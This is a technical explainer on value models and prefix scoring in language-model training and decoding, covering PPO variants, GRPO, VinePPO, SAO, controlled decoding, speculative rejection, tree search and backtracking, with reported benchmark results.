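| | Regular PPO | Shared model with adapter | Shared frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Time per training step (seconds) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |
| Time spent updating the value model (seconds) | 12.4 | 13.0 | 0 |

The frozen version used 27% less memory and 19% less time. Nikulkov notes that the adapter version saved no time partly because its code was inefficient.

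Nikulkov measured quality by scoring responses to 1,000 held-out prompts with a different reward model. The frozen version scored about as well as regular PPO, and its policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 26% lower. A language-model judge preferred the adapter version on 33.7% of prompts and regular PPO on 34.3%, and its other verdicts were ties or depended on the order of the responses. The judge did not evaluate the frozen version, so the only evidence of that version's quality is the reward model's scores.

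A frozen model's estimates become outdated as the policy changes, because they assume continuations like those in the training data. Nikulkov set $\lambda = 1$, so the estimates served only as a baseline, and their errors could add variance to the gradient but not bias. The matching quality therefore shows that the baseline was good enough, but not that a policy could safely bootstrap from the same frozen model at $\lambda = 0.95$, where outdated estimates would bias the gradient.

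Sharing one network between the reward model and the value model doesn't correct its reward errors. If the network overrates flattery, its values for flattering prefixes will also be too high, so the advantages may look normal. But the inflated baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient, and the inflated final score still pushes the policy toward flattery.

Nikulkov added the KL penalty directly to the policy's loss rather than to the reward, which kept it out of the advantages and let the shared network act as a value model. TCRM predicts only the final score, so if the penalty were part of the reward, TCRM's estimates would be too high by the expected future penalties.

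The shared model is also accurate from the first update, while a value model that started from a standard reward model needed 20 to 30 updates to catch up. Nikulkov tried freezing the policy for 25 updates to give the value model time to improve, but the resulting policy was clearly worse than one that trained from the start, because it had learned nothing from the responses in those updates. Value pretraining also uses responses that don't improve the policy, but it happens before the main run, and developers can reuse the result in later runs.

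### GRPO and VinePPO: sampling instead of a value model

The baseline doesn't have to come from a network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response with the group's average. If the scores are $R_1, \dots, R_G$, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

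The mean reward of the sampled responses is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value under the current policy. It needs no training and can't become outdated. If five of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each token has an advantage of +0.77 in correct responses and −1.29 in incorrect ones.

GRPO saves the memory and computation that a value model would need, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a solution starts with a sound step and then fails, that step is penalized as much as the later mistake. Over many groups, a sound first step still gets a higher average advantage than a flawed one because responses that start with it succeed more often, but the signal is noisier than it would be with accurate values for later prefixes.

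When all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight responses.

Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues combined sampling with token-level credit in *VinePPO* (2024). Their method keeps PPO's update but replaces the value model with sampling. At each step of a solution, the current policy generates several continuations, and their average score is the value estimate. Math-Shepherd calculates its soft labels the same way, but VinePPO repeats the calculation throughout training, so its estimates are always for the current policy.

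Sampled values are noisy, but their errors average to zero at every prefix. The last sum in the GAE error formula therefore does too, and the policy can bootstrap from the estimates without bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's trained value networks were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. On the MATH and GSM8K problems, VinePPO outperformed PPO and reached PPO's accuracy with up to nine times fewer gradient updates and up to three times less computing time.

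The computation required grows quickly with the length of the response. Suppose a 10,000-token response has 100 steps, and the policy generates nine continuations from each. If the continuations average 5,000 tokens, valuing the response requires generating 4.5 million tokens. Restarting from the middle of an episode is difficult for robots, and it can also be difficult for an agent that has already changed files or sent requests to a website.

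### The value model's return in GLM-5.2

GRPO became popular for training reasoning models, and the Chinese company Z.ai used it for earlier GLM models. Z.ai then switched to PPO with a value model for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.2's training tasks ran so long that the team divided each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average across attempts.

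*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the method and describes a further problem with groups. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating while other responses are still in progress, so that processors don't sit idle. But GRPO can't use a response until the slowest one in its group has finished. By then the policy has changed, and the responses that finished earlier are out of date.

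Their method, SAO, uses one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. With no group to average over, the quality of the baseline depends on the value model, and most of SAO's changes concern how that model trains:

- Before reinforcement learning, the value model goes through pretraining on a large set of responses.
- It gets two updates for every update of the policy, so that it can keep up as the policy changes.
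- Its attention layers stay frozen, because training them made the gradients large and unstable.
- Its own targets use $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's advantages use VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 1.5$.

An agent's episode also contains text that the policy didn't write, such as the output of a program it ran. SAO skips these tokens and computes a single TD error from the last token of one action to the first token of the next. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out randomness from the environment, but it does so only partly, because the value at the start of the next action still reflects what the program returned. Skipping does prevent a long output from adding thousands of factors of $\lambda$ between one action and the next.

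Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which solved math problems using Python. The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems. The GRPO version in the table includes SAO's rule for ignoring tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the policy generated them.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with SAO's rule | 93.5 | 70.8 |
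| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one value update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with all value-model weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent scores as the baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

SAO's lead over GRPO is modest, at about one problem out of 30 on AIME. The lead also depends on how the value model is trained, because removing either the second update or the frozen attention layers puts SAO behind GRPO on one of the two tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, training raised the score from 23.0% to 29.8% with SAO and to 27.0% with GRPO.

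Without SAO's rule for outdated tokens, VAPO collapsed after about 90 updates in this asynchronous setting, and GRPO after about 160. VAPO's collapse shows that a value model alone doesn't keep training stable when the responses are out of date, although *VAPO* had reported no crashes in its own experiments.

Z.ai also used a related method for episodes too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a summary when the window is nearly full, then continues from it. A value model can estimate the chance of success from each new summary, while GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole episode.

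Li and colleagues report that their method, using the model GLM-4.5-Air, scores 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.8% for a GRPO-based method that also trains the summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the scores are 26.2% and 21.3%. Li and colleagues credit the value model for the gains, but when they changed only how the loss weights short and long segments, their method's scores fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, no better than the GRPO-based method's. The value model may therefore need the right weighting to help, or the weighting may explain much of the gain.

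Later work has kept the value model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai used SAO again for GLM-5.3. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, using 20 steps of value pretraining and two value updates per policy update. In Occamy-1.0, SAO and CompactionRL, the value model starts as a copy of the policy or of the policy's starting model, not of a reward model.

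Value pretraining still matters with this kind of start. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced a light version of SAO without it and found that it consistently trailed GRPO early in training. *Li²SAO* proposes beginning with group comparisons while the value model learns, then switching to single responses once its estimates are accurate enough. Even then, token-level values helped mainly in long tasks with many tool calls. On reasoning problems answered in a single turn, they improved little on a baseline that gives the whole response one value.

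These accounts describe Z.ai's models and some smaller ones. They don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use value models to train their strongest systems.

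## Using scores of partial responses during generation

After training, developers usually keep the policy and discard the value model. But a program can use scores of partial responses to steer a frozen language model during generation. The program can change next-token probabilities, drop weak drafts before they are finished, or search a tree of possible continuations. All three methods add computation to every response, while training happens only once.

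### Reweighting the next token

At each position, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate token by a factor that grows with the score of the prefix plus that token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This exactly reproduces the best policy under a KL penalty only if the factor comes from the soft value, which assumes that this best policy writes the rest of the response.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead use the ordinary value under the frozen model:

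$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,a)}$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the expected final score if token $a$ is added to prefix $s$ and the remaining tokens are generated without guidance, although in practice guidance continues. For each token, this rule provably maximizes the advantage weighted by $\lambda$ minus that token's KL penalty.

In the two-branch example, with $\lambda = 10$, the ordinary value makes the model take the sound step more than 99.9% of the time. With the soft value at the matching penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the model takes it 87% of the time, because a guided model can usually recover from the flawed step. Both guided models almost always reach the correct answer, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.61 with the ordinary value and 0.48 with the soft value.

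If answers are either right or wrong, an exact rule needs only the current model's value. Multiplying each token's probability by the model's chance of success after choosing it produces correct responses in the same proportions as the original model does. The sound step gets $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ and the flawed one $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, which again makes the sound step 87% likely.

### Controlled Decoding's two scorers

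Mudgal and colleagues trained two versions of their prefix scorer. CD-FUDGE, based on the 2021 method FUDGE, uses Monte Carlo learning. The frozen model generates responses, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. CD-Q uses TD learning. Its target is the average of the scorer's own outputs over all possible next tokens, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. Q-learning, which the name suggests, uses the maximum instead. CD-Q can train on responses from other models, but it still needs the frozen model's probabilities to compute the target.

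Either scorer can guide the choice of single tokens or whole blocks. In the blockwise version, the frozen model generates $K$ alternative blocks of $M$ tokens, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from it.

Tests on a small PaLM 2 model compared the reward that each method gained for a given KL divergence. When the reward was the length of the response, blockwise CD-Q with $K = 6$ matched best-of-50 while generating about an eighth as much text. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did clearly worse, and its length predictions were noisier.

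The TD scorer's advantage did not carry over to ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With either scorer, guiding single tokens helped little, while guiding blocks helped substantially but less than best-of-K. One likely reason is that even when comparing finished responses, the scorers picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

Comparisons at equal $K$ also depended on the task. For length, blockwise CD-Q beat best-of-K applied to a DPO-trained model at $K = 4$, 8 and 16. For helpfulness and harmlessness at $K = 4$, adding CD-Q to a DPO-trained model worked about as well as adding best-of-K. The blockwise method can show the user the first block immediately, while best-of-K has to finish every response first. The scorers worked with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining.

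### Guidance from a whole-response reward model

A simpler approach is to score prefixes with an existing reward model. ARGS (2024) scores each candidate token by adding its log probability to the reward model's score for the prefix extended with that token. Rashid and colleagues point out that the reward model's scores for prefixes can be arbitrary, so ARGS may leave early choices unguided or push the text in the wrong direction.

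PARGS uses a reward model trained on pairs of prefixes. Its token probabilities provably don't match those of any single RLHF policy, because an exact match would require summing over every possible continuation. The table shows the average reward that a separate reward model gives to finished responses.

| Method | Summaries of Reddit posts | UltraFeedback (general prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 |
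| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |

PARGS beats ARGS, as the theory predicts. But ARGS, which applies a whole-response reward model to prefixes, also beats Controlled Decoding, whose scorer was trained to predict the final score from prefixes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a whole-response reward model can score prefixes arbitrarily, not that it always does. Best-of-10, which applies the reward model only to finished responses, has the best results on UltraFeedback, by a wide margin, and on a dialogue task.

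PARGS scores ten candidates for every token. Rashid and colleagues estimate that this adds 4.3 times the language model's own computation when the language model is GPT-2 large, and 0.47 times when it is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the language model's computation. The PARGS estimates assume that the reward model only has to process the newest token. But the reward model, DeBERTa, reads text in both directions, so each new token changes its computation for the whole prefix, and the actual added computation should be higher.

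### Dropping weak drafts early

When a program drops some drafts and lets the same language model finish the others, it needs the value under the current model. Maystre and colleagues used a trained verifier to make one such cut after ten tokens, which saved about a quarter to a third of the tokens. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, make repeated cuts with an ordinary reward model. Their method exploits the fact that short drafts take up little memory:

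1. The language model starts far more drafts than the processor could hold at full length, up to several thousand.
2. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores every unfinished draft.
3. The program drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half.
4. The remaining drafts continue until memory fills up again or they are finished, and the program returns the finished draft with the highest score.

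The method relies on a correlation between early and final scores. For a prompt asking how to steal money from a bank account, a draft that began with a refusal scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 when finished. A draft that began to explain how to do it scored −1.88 early on and −0.50 when finished. In one set of 1,000 drafts, applying the best possible cutoff score at 256 tokens would have kept the draft with the highest final score and saved about 85% of the tokens. That cutoff is known only in hindsight because it depends on that draft's early score.

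Nikulkov found that standard reward models barely beat guessing when their scores at the middle of a response were used to predict people's choices. The correlation Sun and colleagues found doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they tested whether the early score predicted the same model's final score, and they used different reward models. They suggest that reward models trained as value functions would make much more accurate predictions for their method.

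With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, speculative rejection on one GPU achieved a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. When GPT-4 Turbo compared outputs from three language models against best-of-120 outputs, speculative rejection won 66% of the time on average and best-of-3840 won 63%. With Mistral 7B, however, best-of-3840 won more often, 76% to 69%. The gain was smaller for a chat-tuned Llama model, whose short responses left less room to stop weak ones early. Some of the measured speedup may come from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient system for their method but ran the baseline with a standard library function.

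Dropping the drafts with the lowest expected scores can discard the ones most likely to produce the best response, even when those expected scores are exact. Suppose some drafts always end with a score of 3, while others end with 10 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7. The risky drafts have a lower average, 2.3, but ten of them produce at least one 10 about 97% of the time. This problem can't occur when the final score is 0 or 1, because a higher average then always means a higher chance of success.

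### Tree search with PPO's value model

The value model from PPO already predicts how the trained policy will do from a prefix. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use it for Monte Carlo tree search. Before choosing each token, the program runs a number of simulations, each with four stages:

1. Starting from the current prefix, it moves down the tree until it reaches a prefix that it hasn't explored.
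2. It adds the policy's most probable next tokens as branches.
3. The value model scores the new prefix.
4. The program passes this score back up the tree, updating the averages along the path.

In the first stage, the program chooses the token that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

where $N$ counts visits, $s'$ is the prefix after adding $a$, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The second term favours tokens that are probable under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. After the simulations, the program picks the next token according to how often it visited each branch.

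The search starts from values under the current policy, including the expected KL penalties. As visits concentrate on the better branches, the averaged values move toward those of a better policy, so the value model doesn't have to predict how much the search will improve the text.

Liu and colleagues start the $Q$ of each untried branch at the value of its parent, rather than at 0 as in the standard algorithm. This change turned out to be important because PPO's values can be in the tens. If untried branches started at 0, the search would keep choosing a branch with an estimate of 20 over them.

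On a task that required positive continuations of negative prompts, the search succeeded 34 percentage points more often than sampling from the same policy, and the gain was 26 points for negative continuations of positive prompts. It also reduced toxicity by 34% on another task, and human judges preferred its chatbot responses slightly more often. Best-of-50 improved the sentiment results little or not at all, but it used the value model to select the response, so this comparison doesn't show how well it would do with the actual reward. The search also takes a lot of computation, because each simulation usually requires running both the policy and the value model, and the program repeats the simulations for every token.

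### Value-guided search in long reasoning

Searching token by token is impractical when a model reasons for more than 10,000 tokens. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) instead searches in blocks of 4,096 tokens. The program keeps several partial solutions, has the language model write two possible next blocks for each, and keeps the better-scoring ones. It then chooses the final answer by a majority vote weighted by each finished solution's score.

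The scorer is a value model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four DeepSeek models of different sizes generated the openings of the responses in its training data, and the smallest, also with 1.5 billion parameters, completed them. The scores therefore estimate the chance of success if the smallest DeepSeek model generates the rest.

The table compares the search with a plain majority vote on four high-school math competitions. Both methods use the same number of generations, and scoring adds less than 1% to the computation.

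| Model that writes the solutions | Generations | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

A single sample from the smallest model was right 19.4% of the time. Unweighted voting among full solutions raised accuracy to 39.7%, weighting the votes by the value model's scores raised it to 43.2%, and searching raised it to 45.7%, so most of the improvement came from voting. The paper's abstract gives 64 generations as enough for the 45.7% result, but its results table gives 256. The search also shortened responses by about 12%.

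The gain is small for the largest model, and on one competition, AIME 2025, the search scored 59.6, below the 67.0 from majority vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the value model's training data. The scores may also reflect the wrong continuation policy. A value model trained on the weaker model's endings could discard partial solutions that the stronger model would have corrected, such as those that open with the flawed step in the two-branch example.

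Other scorers helped less. With the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, search reached 40.2 when guided by Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 41.6 when guided by *Math-Shepherd*'s. Both reward models were trained on much shorter solutions. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the new data reached 42.3 when it guided search, compared with 40.6 when it only weighted the votes. Its scores for partial responses were therefore useful even though it was trained only on complete ones.

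The comparison at equal computation leaves out the computation needed to train the value model. The model's training data contain more than 30 billion tokens, as much text as 256 generations for each of roughly 10,000 problems. The method therefore makes more sense when developers will reuse the value model many times.

*KARL* (2026) applies the same kind of search to agents that look up information. Its value model is trained on the trained agent's own attempts, so it scores partial responses under the same policy that will continue them. The loss excludes tokens the agent did not write. The paper reports that a 4-billion-parameter value model is enough to steer the agent toward better results.

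### How small errors compound

Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found that 4,096 worked best. At that size, the value model is used only about three times in an average response of about 11,000 tokens. Token-level guidance involves thousands of choices, and small errors in each can add up.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. A response is correct if it contains no c, so a and b are equally good. Suppose the scorer overestimates by 10% after every a and is exact otherwise. Every guided response is still correct, but guidance picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, and the distortion grows with length. After 100 letters, a response of all a's is about 100 times as likely as it should be. After 10,000 letters, a typical response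 has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, though chance alone would shift the count by only about 50.

We can see where the errors come from by writing out the probability of a whole guided response. Suppose the program multiplies each token's probability by the estimated success rate $\hat V$. Then

$$\hat\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\hat V(s_T)}{\hat V(s_0)}\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\hat V(s_t)}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat V(s_t,a)\big]}$$

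where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ the finished response. If $\hat V$ satisfies the Bellman equation, every fraction in the product is 1, and only the scores at the start and end matter. Otherwise, each token contributes another factor. In the letter example, the factor is about 1.05 after an a and 0.95 after a b.

A scorer can therefore be wrong without its errors compounding, as long as its scores are consistent with one another. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for scorers that are exact value functions of some other reward. Log-ratio scores are always consistent in this way, because their running sum is the soft value of the total score the model gives the full response. TD training directly reduces mismatches between scores, which is a reason to use it for token-level guidance even when it needs as much data as Monte Carlo learning.

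A delayed score causes a different failure. Suppose the reward is the share of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the scorer gives each prefix the correct value for the prefix one token shorter. Both possible next tokens then get the same score, and guidance has no effect, because a choice changes the score only after the next token is added. In the paper's example, the ideal policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time, but the guided model still writes it 50% of the time.

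### What backtracking repairs

To use such late information, the program has to be able to undo a choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves through the tree of prefixes at random and can go backward as well as forward. At prefix $s$, it gives these weights to its possible moves:

$$\text{add token } a:\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\hat V(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{remove the last token}:\ \hat V(s)$$

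It also stays where it is half the time, a technical condition that makes the long-run behaviour settle.

With these weights, the program in the long run crosses each link between two prefixes equally often in both directions. A finished response has only one link, back to its last prefix. The program therefore visits finished responses in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times their final score, regardless of errors in the scores of partial responses.

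In the two-branch example, suppose the scorer swaps the values, giving 0.2 to the sound step and 0.9 to the flawed one. Guidance without backtracking then takes the sound step only 25% of the time, because the weights are $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. With backtracking, the program can go back from the flawed step with a weight of 0.9, which is the step's score, or move on to a correct answer with a weight of 0.2, which reflects how well the solution can actually end. So 82% of its moves from the flawed step go back, compared with only 18% from the sound step. In the long run, 87% of its finished solutions contain the sound step, which is the right proportion.

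As a shortcut, the experiments stop at the first finished response. Here that would give 60%, which is much better than 25% but still biased. Backtracking also can't correct errors in the final score. If a reward model scores flattering answers too highly, VGB will produce too many of them.

The proof requires exact final scores and estimates within a constant factor of the true values. Under these conditions, the number of moves in a run grows roughly with the square of the response's length $H$. Runs often end on an unfinished prefix, so the program may have to repeat them, which raises the total to about $H^3$. A known modification brings it back to $H^2$. For 1,000 tokens, $H^2$ is on the order of a million moves, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. Treating 100 tokens as one move reduces $H$ to 10, but the program then has to sample candidate blocks. Sampling complete responses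 until one is acceptable can take exponentially long.

VGB combined accuracy and variety better than blockwise best-of-N when completing strings of balanced brackets, with a similar number of calls to the language model. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70 but did no better on two other measures. It also wrote more coherent sentences without the letter "e" than a filter that only blocks forbidden tokens, which can't undo an opening that leaves no natural way to continue. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these gains mostly required extra computation. Their tasks were short, and they did not test long mathematical reasoning or compare VGB with majority voting.
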